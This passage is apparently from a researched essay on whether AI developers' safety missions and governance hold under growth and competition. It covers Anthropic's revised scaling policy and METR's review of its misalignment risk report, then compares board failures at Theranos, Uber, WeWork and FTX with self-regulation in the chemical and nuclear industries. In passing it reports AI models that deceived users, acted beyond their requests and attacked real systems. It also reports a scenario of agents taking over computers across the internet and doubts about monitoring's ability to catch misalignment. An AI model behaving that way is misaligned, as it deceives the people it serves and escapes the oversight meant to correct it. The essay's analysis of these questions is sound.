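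| xAI | Legal status as a public benefit corporation | Ended in May 2024 | No equivalent legal duty |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023, required stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. PC Gamer quotes the company as writing then that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

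*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares the old and new versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic now commits unconditionally only to measures it thinks it can manage alone, such as keeping its current protections against chemical and biological weapons. It moved harder measures, including security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic used to start from a high standard that it could lower if competitors didn't keep up, but it now starts from a lower standard that it will raise if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

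Anthropic also changed when AI that does AI research triggers extra duties. Previously, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, the company had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The trigger is now a model that can fit two years of progress into one, and Anthropic no longer promises to make that case. Seven months later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave AI's growing ability to build its successors as his first reason for wanting the industry to slow down.

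Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the revision. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, but laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended. The federal government had done little about safety. No company could achieve the strongest security outlined in the policy without help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could force a pause.

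The old promise was also weaker than most people thought. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. In the second version, it widened this exception to any case where a competitor was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund fault the company for letting people believe the promise was binding. They disliked the revision at first but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. Their main remaining worries are that other companies will use the revision as an excuse, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

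According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and expected it to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business. The revision partly fits the pattern of a shared purpose weakening. Anthropic withdrew the promise before the demanding part took effect, and a published report that risks are too high is a weaker restraint than a duty to stop. But Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. The promise failed mainly because of competitors, and a stronger shared purpose among Anthropic's staff could not have restrained them.

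By July 2026 Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Frequent revisions may mean that a company is learning, but they make it harder for employees to hold managers to any particular wording. Non-binding goals have also had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards almost three months ahead of its target date, though Anthropic both set that goal and judged whether it had met it.

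Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, discovered the change in OpenAI's mission while reading its tax returns. OpenAI's *Form 990* (2024) gave the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A year later, its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* gave it as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

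The missing "safely" is rather weak evidence, though it has attracted the most attention. The new sentence closely resembles one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, and the company still wrote of AI that "safely benefits humanity" elsewhere in the same return. The restructuring a few weeks earlier had also given directors a stricter legal duty on safety. The missing words about financial return matter more, because OpenAI had just removed the cap on what its investors could earn.

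Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. The company gave up that status in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The public learned of it the following year, when CNBC reported on the state's records. This is the clearest retreat of the three, since xAI dropped a legal duty without public explanation. But the company had the status for only about a year, so its case is better evidence of how easily an owner can discard a legal form than of how growth affects a purpose that people once held.

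### Scores on voluntary commitments

Critics chose those examples because they look bad, so the examples can't show how well companies keep their promises in general. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, based on what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

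The score partly measures openness, since a company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero. Still, the company that critics most often accuse of drifting from its mission scored highest, which casts some doubt on judging a company's purpose by its reputation.

In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025, a panel of experts graded eight developers on more than 30 measures. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five were in the D range. No company scored above a D on planning for the most extreme risks. Anthropic's overall grade was the same as in the previous edition that summer, and OpenAI's had risen from a C. The index shows no decline at the two companies over those few months, but it was published too early to cover the events of 2026.

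### Those who left and those who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, he said the companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and "gambling with our lives". David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit around the start of October and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*).

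Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he leads the team that looks for flaws in the company's alignment work, which aims to make models behave as people intend. He put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning an AI far more capable than people. He also judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, so he could consistently think there was still time to help from inside the company.

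Coxon and Hubinger both thought the danger was grave, so their opposite choices probably depended on where each thought they could do more about it. An employee who stays can object before a decision and see evidence that outsiders can't, while one who leaves can speak freely and doesn't help build the next model. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, argued firmly for leaving in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, published on 8 October 2026.

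If safety-minded employees leave an AI company, they will weaken the shared-purpose approach there, because fewer people will report problems. That is a good reason to stay only if managers act on such reports. If managers ignore them, the employee's presence mostly lends the company credibility.

OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Amodei gave Anthropic's fullest answer to its critics in an essay on 30 November. By then a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and Coxon had spoken at a protest outside its offices on the day its shares began trading. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei said the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than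 100 others from the teams that build its models. This is a more substantial reply than a statement of values, because those engineers would otherwise have been improving the company's products.

Despite the resignations, a shared concern about safety seems to have lasted fairly well among employees of rival AI companies. Before Coxon left, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers had signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace" AI. The AI Daily Brief lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The harder problem is that most of the people who share this purpose don't decide what their companies do, and the decision-makers say that competition limits them.

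### Did the costly decisions come from the mission?

#### OpenAI's shelved model

OpenAI gave up an October launch and perhaps some customers when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market in November.

A sense of mission would explain OpenAI's decision to hold the model back, but so would concern for its reputation. Businesses don't want software that lies to them and does things they haven't asked for, so OpenAI also had commercial reasons. Fear of regulation would explain the decision too. The UK's AI Security Institute published its worrying results on an earlier Astra model the same day, and OpenAI signed the White House Accord the day after. A company without a mission might well have made the same choice, so the decision is only weak evidence that OpenAI was acting on its mission.

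#### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2025 Anthropic introduced versions of its Claude models for national security agencies and won a Defense Department contract, and Claude became the first frontier model cleared for the government's classified networks, according to Fudan University. But Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

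Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that also threatened its business with other military contractors. The contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 1% of the $16.8 billion that Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026. The label put far more revenue at risk. Anthropic told a court in March that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars that year, although a company suing over its losses has a reason to give a high estimate.

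Anthropic kept growing despite whatever it lost. Mowshowitz notes that its third-quarter revenue was 45% higher than the previous quarter's. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's prospectus still lists the Pentagon among its risks.

Fear of the government can't explain Anthropic's refusal, since fear would have led it to give in. Reputation explains some of it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. By that account, Anthropic expects to gain from behaving well, so the same choice will often serve both its mission and its reputation. But in February nobody could have been confident that grateful recruits and customers would make up for a hostile government. Of all the decisions discussed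 here, the refusal is the best evidence that a mission can hold under pressure.

However, this is evidence only about promises that a company can keep whatever its competitors do. Anthropic kept two specific limits on what customers may do, but in the same month it dropped its promise to pause, which could have been very expensive to keep if competitors had not paused too.

#### Anthropic's six-week delay

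In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if its safety work had not progressed enough by January (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic had also delayed the general release of some new models because its misuse filters weren't good enough, and had restricted its own employees' use of another model.

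In the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training, but only after their models had attacked real systems. Both asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review what had happened. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator whom many take to be an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively," in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). By Amodei's account, the November delay was proactive.

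Despite the delay, Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, adding roughly $250 billion to its value. Part of the rise may have had nothing to do with safety, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Whatever its cause, the gain means that outsiders can infer little from the delay about what the company would do if its shareholders were losing money.

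Political changes also gave AI companies good reason to look careful. Less than a month earlier, voters angry about AI had helped decide the midterm elections, and the Democrats' leader in the House had said that regulating AI would be a priority for the new majority.

But Amodei asked for more regulation than a company acting only out of fear would want. He called for mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and for a power to block models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. He also opposed any federal law that would broadly stop states from going further or weaken companies' liability for harm, a position Mowshowitz (2026) describes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Strict rules can help an established company by burdening newcomers, but continued liability mostly exposes Anthropic itself. Mowshowitz judges that the company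 sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it and sometimes doesn't, which seems fair.

### Whether sincere people see the danger

Even a lasting shared purpose can fail to protect people if those who hold it misjudge the risk. OpenAI staff saw signs of the company's 2026 agent incident in May but did not understand what they meant until July.

METR looked at the same problem at Anthropic, which had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. In October, METR (2026) published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

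METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in the risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic deserves some credit for letting a critic see material that made it look worse, which a company that cared only about its image would have been less likely to do. But the review also undermines the idea that outsiders can leave the judgment to people who care. If the risk is low because the models have limited capabilities, Anthropic's assurance will lose its value as the models improve, however sincere its staff remain.

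### What one company won't do alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued for going slower. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agent incident suggested to him that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might take over computers across the internet. He argued that an extra year or two would let researchers greatly reduce the chance of disaster, because current models are finally capable enough that researchers can learn something useful from them.

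Under his plan, outside evaluators would get the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access, which does not by itself slow anything down.

The October prospectus was even more cautious. Mowshowitz reads it as ruling out any slowdown that Anthropic's competitors don't join. He also finds that the business plan centers on using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The investors who bought shares in November were backing a company whose chief executive had said in September that this process might advance faster than humans could control it.

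Critics doubted that the calls to slow down were sincere. When Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option of a pause, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and about to list its shares, and argued that the industry shouldn't police itself. A slowdown that binds everyone does suit whoever is ahead. OpenAI similarly said in June that democratic governments must set the rules, not "private companies acting alone", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

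The delay in November went a little beyond what the prospectus had led investors to expect, and the size of Anthropic's lead helps to explain why it could. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose a company is $\ell$ days ahead, brings out $n$ generations of models a year, and waits $w$ days before using each one to help build the next. If its competitors don't wait, and all else is equal, its lead after a year is

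$$\ell - nw$$

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more powerful model in this way. Anthropic is trying out 14 days. If it had a 90-day lead over rivals that didn't wait, and built three generations of models a year, waiting 14 days for each would leave it 48 days ahead after a year, while waiting 60 days would leave it 90 days behind. This calculation overstates the lost time, since other work continues during the wait, but it shows how a company could sincerely recommend 60 days for everyone and adopt only 14 itself.

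It also suggests that only the leading companies can be cautious without falling behind, and only for about as long as their lead lasts. This matches Anthropic's policy of going beyond its basic safeguards when it has a clear lead. A company that is already behind would fall further behind if it slowed down.

Even the leader's delay is small compared with its pace of progress. In a separate study in the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year with a six-week delay still brings about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate.

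In January 2027, Anthropic has to decide whether to extend the delay, and it plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by the 15th, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If Anthropic extends the delay even though a competitor has overtaken it, that will be much better evidence of a lasting purpose than the first six weeks were.

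## What governance failures at other fast-growing companies show

Anthropic's revenue was 45% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. A director relying on the second quarter's figures would have pictured a company about 70% of its actual size. Growth this fast could weaken a board whatever its legal powers, and the troubles of other fast-growing companies suggest how.

### How fast growth could weaken a board

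Directors always learn what a company is doing after some delay, and the delay costs them more when the company is growing quickly. Suppose a company multiplies its size by $G$ each year and the directors' information is $L$ years old. The share of the current business that is newer than their information is

$$1-G^{-L}$$

| Yearly growth | Information 3 months old | Information 18 months old |
|---|---|---|
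| 5% | 1% | 7% |
| Company doubles | 16% | 65% |
| Company triples | 24% | 81% |

Directors normally see figures every few months, but investors without a board seat may wait much longer. Pollman (2020), in *Private Company Lies*, explains that startups usually negotiate what to disclose during funding rounds, which occur every 12 to 24 months. Investors in one of Uber's later rounds reportedly received no financial information beyond a list of risks.

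A board can shorten the delay and keep up with fast growth by asking for more frequent reports. But someone must first build the systems that produce them, and startups tend to do this late. Stanford Graduate School of Business surveyed 53 founders and chief executives of 47 companies that listed their shares between 2010 and 2018. The companies were nine years old on average when they listed, and almost all had turned to governance only when they began planning the listing, about three years earlier (Freewritings, 2019). A typical company in the survey therefore operated for about six years before making governance a priority.

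Founders also gain bargaining power when money is plentiful, because they can take it from the investors who ask for the least control. *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle* (Ewens and Malenko, 2025) traced the directors of 7,780 venture-backed startups between 2002 and 2017. At the first round of funding, founders and other executives controlled 47% of the boards. By the fourth round, investors controlled 62%. In between, the typical board had two executives, two investors and one independent director who could break ties.

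Investors now take control later than they used to. After the second funding round, they controlled 60% of the boards of startups that first raised money in 2003, but only about 25% of those that first did so in 2013. Ewens and Malenko link this to the growing supply of capital. They also used Amazon's introduction of cloud computing in 2006 to test whether founders keep more control when they need less money. Cloud computing let startups rent computing power instead of buying hardware. In the industries that benefited most, investors became less likely to control boards than in other industries.

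Ewens and Malenko's results are good evidence that bargaining power affects who controls a board. But their study did not track misconduct, so it can't show whether founder-controlled boards allow more of it.

### Four boards that acted late

| | What directors could legally do | What they knew | Who forced a change | Company's age by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | Question the founder, whose votes could replace them | Mostly what she told them | Employees and a newspaper | About 12 years |
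| Uber | Investigate and discipline managers | Enough to start asking questions | A former engineer, then the board and investors | About 8 years |
| WeWork | Refuse deals that enriched the founder, whose votes could replace them | A good deal of his conduct | Investors who read its prospectus | About 9 years |
| FTX | Little in practice, as outside investors had no seats | Very little | Customers who withdrew their money | About 3 years |

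Theranos claimed its machine could run medical tests on a drop of blood. Employees told The Wall Street Journal that the company ran most patients' tests on other manufacturers' machines and that its own gave unreliable results. Federal regulators found that the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and another executive had told investors to expect more than $100 million of revenue in 2014, but the company took in barely $100,000 that year. The board had famous members, but Pollman reports that Holmes limited what each person knew so that only she had the full picture. Directors could still have asked an independent laboratory to test the machine. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022.

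Uber's directors had more warning. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) says that the investors on its board tolerated a series of scandals under the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, including spying on regulators, harassing journalists and ignoring credible complaints of sexual harassment. On 19 February 2017 Susan Fowler, a former engineer, published a blog post about her treatment at Uber, and SHRM says the post triggered an investigation. According to CBS News, Fowler had reported a manager and learned that he would get only a lecture because he was a "high performer".

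Uber's board hired the law firm Covington & Burling, and the former US attorney general Eric Holder led the inquiry. The firm's lawyers searched databases of more than 3 million documents and organised anonymous focus groups. The full board unanimously adopted all the firm's recommendations (Covington & Burling (2018)). The lawyers advised Uber to give some of Kalanick's responsibilities to others and to stop excusing high performers (Fortune (2017)). They also recommended more independent directors and an independent chair.

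Uber published only 13 pages of recommendations and kept the findings private. Insurance Journal (2017) inferred from the recommendations that the company had few policies to protect employees and little board supervision. Kalanick went on leave that June and resigned a week later, after large investors demanded it. The process took four months from Fowler's post, so the board had enough authority to change the company but had not used it.

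The board of WeWork, which rented out shared office space, went along with lavish perks, nepotism and deals that benefited the founder, Adam Neumann, according to Broughman and Wansley. In 2019 the company, which private investors had valued at $47 billion, published a prospectus for a stock market listing. Readers objected so strongly to its losses and governance that the valuation fell by 70% almost at once, and WeWork called off the listing. Pollman notes that Neumann left with a $1.7 billion payout, while the stock options of more than 10,000 employees became worthless.

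FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, took billions of dollars from its customers. Broughman and Wansley point out that its venture investors, including Sequoia, did not see this happening because they had not taken board seats. When FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, John Ray, who had also worked on the bankruptcy of the energy company Enron (Fortune, 2022), took over as chief executive. He wrote in a court declaration that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls" (quoted in Axios, *Bankrupt FTX’s new chief describes “unprecedented” failure of corporate controls*, 2022). The filing sorted more than 130 companies into four groups (Protos, *FTX bankruptcy*), and even a diligent director would have struggled to follow money through that many.

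Better information might have protected Theranos's investors and FTX's customers. It would have helped less at Uber and WeWork, where directors knew enough to object but didn't want to confront a successful founder or lacked the votes to overrule him.

### Why a stated mission didn't help

At least three of these companies talked often about a mission. Holmes promised to save lives by catching diseases early. WeWork said in its prospectus that its mission was "to elevate the world's consciousness". FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he was making money to give it away.

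A mission may even make misconduct easier. Pollman cites the legal scholar Donald Langevoort's observation that leaders who believe strongly in a group's goals find it easier to justify unethical acts on its behalf. Many frauds begin with honest optimism. A founder misses a target, treats it as a temporary setback and hides it to buy time. Later, telling the truth would hurt the employees and customers the company was supposed to help, so the founder feels justified in continuing to lie.

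These examples give reason to distrust a founder's statements of purpose, but they are less informative about a purpose that staff share. Some Theranos employees presumably spoke to a reporter because they cared whether patients got correct results. Their concern helped stop the conduct, but only after they took it outside the company.

### How much misconduct stays hidden

Scandals can't show how much misconduct goes undetected. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates this using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large American listed companies in 2001. After the scandal at Enron, an Andersen client, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion and had to find new auditors. Journalists and investors also had new reason to examine them closely.

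Among companies with more than $750 million in assets, the researchers compared how often frauds that had begun before the scandal came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies. Suppose the extra scrutiny exposed fraud at 3% of the former clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed it at 1% of the others. If fraud was equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny was catching at most a third of it.

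A third was in fact their best estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. To find the total amount of fraud, they divided what observers caught by the chance of being caught:

$$P(\text{fraud})=\frac{P(\text{fraud and caught})}{P(\text{caught}\mid\text{fraud})}$$

The resulting estimate is that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a range of 7% to 14%. The true figure could be higher, since even intense scrutiny misses some cases. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because companies nearly always settle securities fraud lawsuits before a verdict. The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which earlier research supports.

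Startups may hide even more, because fewer people are watching them. Investors can't bet against a private company's shares, so they can't profit that way from finding its problems. Shareholder class actions, which often expose fraud at listed companies, have also played almost no part in private markets. But Pollman acknowledges that nobody can know how common fraud is there.

Booms affect both the temptation to commit fraud and the chance of getting caught. In *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, Wang, Winton and Yu (2010) studied companies that went public in the United States from 1995 to 2005 (dates from Carlson School of Management, *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism*). Companies were more likely to commit fraud when investors were optimistic about their industry, but less likely when investors were extremely optimistic.

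Suppose, as a simplified example, that an investor would lose $10 million on a bad company and could avoid the loss by paying $2 million to check it thoroughly. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance that the company is bad exceeds 20%. An investor who puts the chance at 30% will check, so a company with false accounts will probably get caught. At 10%, the investor trusts good-looking accounts without checking, so a bad company can get funded by lying. At 1%, the investor may fund the company even if its accounts look poor, so the company has no need to lie. Andrew Winton gave the late 1990s, when many companies went public without any revenue, as an example of the last case.

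Povel, Singh and Winton (2007), in *Booms, Busts, and Fraud*, used a similar theory to explain why fraud peaks towards the end of a boom and comes to light in the bust. If they are right, a lack of scandals is not very reassuring while investors are still eager to put money in.

### Why investors may want more risk

Broughman and Wansley think venture capitalists want more risk than founders do, although most scholars have seen them as monitors who restrain founders. A venture fund owns parts of many companies and depends on one or two very large successes. In data from one large investor in venture funds, about 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns. Founders, by contrast, usually have most of their wealth in a single company.

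Suppose a startup can follow a cautious plan that is certain to make it worth $100 million, or a risky plan with a 5% chance of making it worth $3 billion and a 95% chance of leaving it worthless. On average, the risky plan is worth $150 million. If a fund owns stakes in 20 companies that follow the risky plan, and their outcomes are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. But a founder who owns a fifth of one company would give up a certain $20 million and have a 95% chance of ending up with nothing.

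Broughman and Wansley argue that investors win founders over with an unspoken bargain. The investors let a founder sell some shares early, promise not to bring in a new chief executive, and help the founder find another job if the company fails. In return, the founder takes bigger risks. The investors also accept that they will monitor the company less closely.

People outside the bargain can lose from it. If the risky plan's failure would do them $60 million of damage, the expected damage is $57 million. That exceeds the plan's $50 million advantage over the cautious one, so the plan is a bad bet for society, but the fund and the founder would still choose it.

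Broughman and Wansley haven't tested this theory statistically. A simpler explanation is that investors have more money than they can put into good startups, so they give up control to win deals. Ewens and Malenko's findings fit that explanation well. Broughman and Wansley reply that if monitoring makes a company more valuable, competing investors should offer founders a higher price and keep monitoring. Both explanations may be partly right, since an investor who fears losing a deal may also want the founder to take risks.

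*The Unique Challenges of Governing Startups*, a summary of Pollman's research, explains that investors may also avoid confronting founders to protect their relationships with them, and that some boards put growth ahead of compliance. Giving investors more board seats might therefore protect their money without making a company more careful about anyone else's interests. A Sequoia director at FTX might have noticed the missing billions, but Uber had investors on its board and still ignored complaints for years.

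### The companies that didn't fail

Theranos, Uber, WeWork and FTX became well-known examples because something went wrong, so they can't show how often fast growth leads to failure. Suppose 20 of 1,000 fast-growing companies and 20 of 1,000 slow-growing ones have a serious governance failure. If journalists report on 15 of the failures at fast-growing companies and 5 at slow-growing ones, three-quarters of the known failures will involve fast growth, even though both groups had the same failure rate.

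Broughman and Wansley counted more than 1,200 private venture-backed companies worth over $1 billion in early 2023. Four failures would be about a third of 1%, but that isn't a real failure rate, because there were other scandals and surely some that nobody found. Amazon, Apple and Google also grew quickly with venture capital and became some of the world's most valuable companies. Slow growth doesn't guarantee good oversight. Boeing was about a century old when two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

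A fair test would choose companies before anyone knew how they would turn out, record how fast they grew and who controlled their boards, and then look equally hard for misconduct at all of them. None of these studies does that. Wang and colleagues come closest because they started with companies that went public rather than with scandals, but they examined optimism about whole industries instead of each company's growth. The case that fast growth itself weakens boards therefore rests mainly on plausible mechanisms and some studies that support parts of them.

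A low failure rate would not rule out serious harm. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What to Do About Poor Corporate Governance at Unicorns* (2021) points out that startups often fail and innovation requires some risk, but the failure of a very large startup can hurt many people who never chose to take part.

### What carries over to AI developers

A company can endanger the public without misleading investors, so rates of securities fraud don't measure the danger from AI developers. Anthropic's prospectus listed human extinction among its risks. That disclosure protects investors from deception but doesn't reduce the danger. The 10% estimate would be relevant to AI developers only if they lied to investors, for instance about safety test results.

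Outdated information is probably the problem that applies most to AI companies, because it depends on speed rather than dishonesty. An AI company's product can change even faster than its revenue, and directors can miss even a major release, as two OpenAI directors did when they learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

It is less clear whether founders or investors gain bargaining power. That seems to depend on how much money a company needs compared with how much investors are offering. Cloud computing strengthened founders by reducing the money they needed, so the enormous cost of training AI models should strengthen investors. That fits OpenAI, whose investors got rid of the cap on their returns. But Anthropic's founders kept 50.1% of the general vote while raising even larger sums, because so many investors wanted to buy shares.

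Broughman and Wansley's theory applies to lawful risks as well as fraud, so it is more relevant than the fraud studies. Pollman (2025), in *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure*, also names AI as an area that needs structures that allow rapid growth while limiting technology's dangers to society. But the largest AI developers no longer fit the usual venture model. Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth close to $200 billion at the offer price, so a disaster there would hurt them far more than one failed startup hurts a venture fund. They should want Anthropic to avoid risks that could destroy the company, though not necessarily risks that would mainly harm other people.

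This also affects who is likely to raise the alarm. WeWork's prospective investors and FTX's customers acted to protect their own money. If an AI launch is profitable and lawful but endangers strangers, a warning is more likely to come from employees, as it did at Theranos and Uber. Those employees would have to know about the danger and be willing to risk their jobs.

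## Whether outside checks changed conduct in other industries

Few employees will risk their jobs to report a danger, and sometimes nobody inside a company notices it. Other hazardous industries have therefore tried shared codes of conduct, outside inspections, or both. Researchers have measured whether these changed how companies behaved in some of those industries.

### The chemical industry's code

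In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans blamed the whole chemical industry, and the share with a favourable view of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join. The programme's six codes listed more than 100 management practices for work such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

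The codes required members to make an effort but did not require specific results. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste but could do so by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress, without a required outside check. By 2000 the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme relied on embarrassment, new values and the exchange of good methods, so it resembled shared-purpose governance for a whole industry.

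King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether self-regulation reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the federal government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol.

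Large factories emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. King and Lenox therefore estimated what a typical facility of the same size in the same line of business would emit in that year, and scored each facility on the difference:

$$\text{relative emissions} = \text{actual emissions} - \text{predicted emissions}$$

A company's score was the average for its facilities, weighted by size. It improved if its score fell from one year to the next.

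The companies that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business. After 1990 they improved no faster than non-members, and in the main analysis more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The study is good evidence that the programme didn't speed up its members' improvement, but weaker evidence that it slowed that improvement.

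King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined because membership made a dirty company look like a clean one. They also mention a more charitable explanation, that members may have reported their emissions more fully. Toxic emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that it would probably have made anyway.

The industry later added some outside checking. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports the industry's statement that it had replaced the codes with a new management system and required third parties to verify a new security programme. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's research with helping to reform Responsible Care.

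The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 resembled the original programme. Companies with very different records could make the same promises, and outsiders had to judge the companies mostly on what they chose to disclose.

### Nuclear operators who inspected each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body they fund themselves. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, inspect and grade each plant. At private meetings, chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's.

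Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes this as a surprising success for self-regulation. Much of the explanation is that another serious accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country, so each operator had reason to care about the worst-run plant.

Peer pressure was also backed by financial and legal penalties. The operators' mutual insurer considered INPO's grades when it set premiums, so a bad grade cost an operator money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, could shut a plant down. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO's criticism had much more effect once the regulator had acted.

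King and Lenox point to the same difference between INPO and Responsible Care. They report that INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They also note that nuclear power involved fewer companies and that government regulation limited competition between them. An operator that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to a less careful rival.

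Still, the evidence for INPO's success is less rigorous than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every American operator joined, so Rees had no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC also changed its own rules after the accident. The NRC was also a weaker regulator than this account may suggest. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

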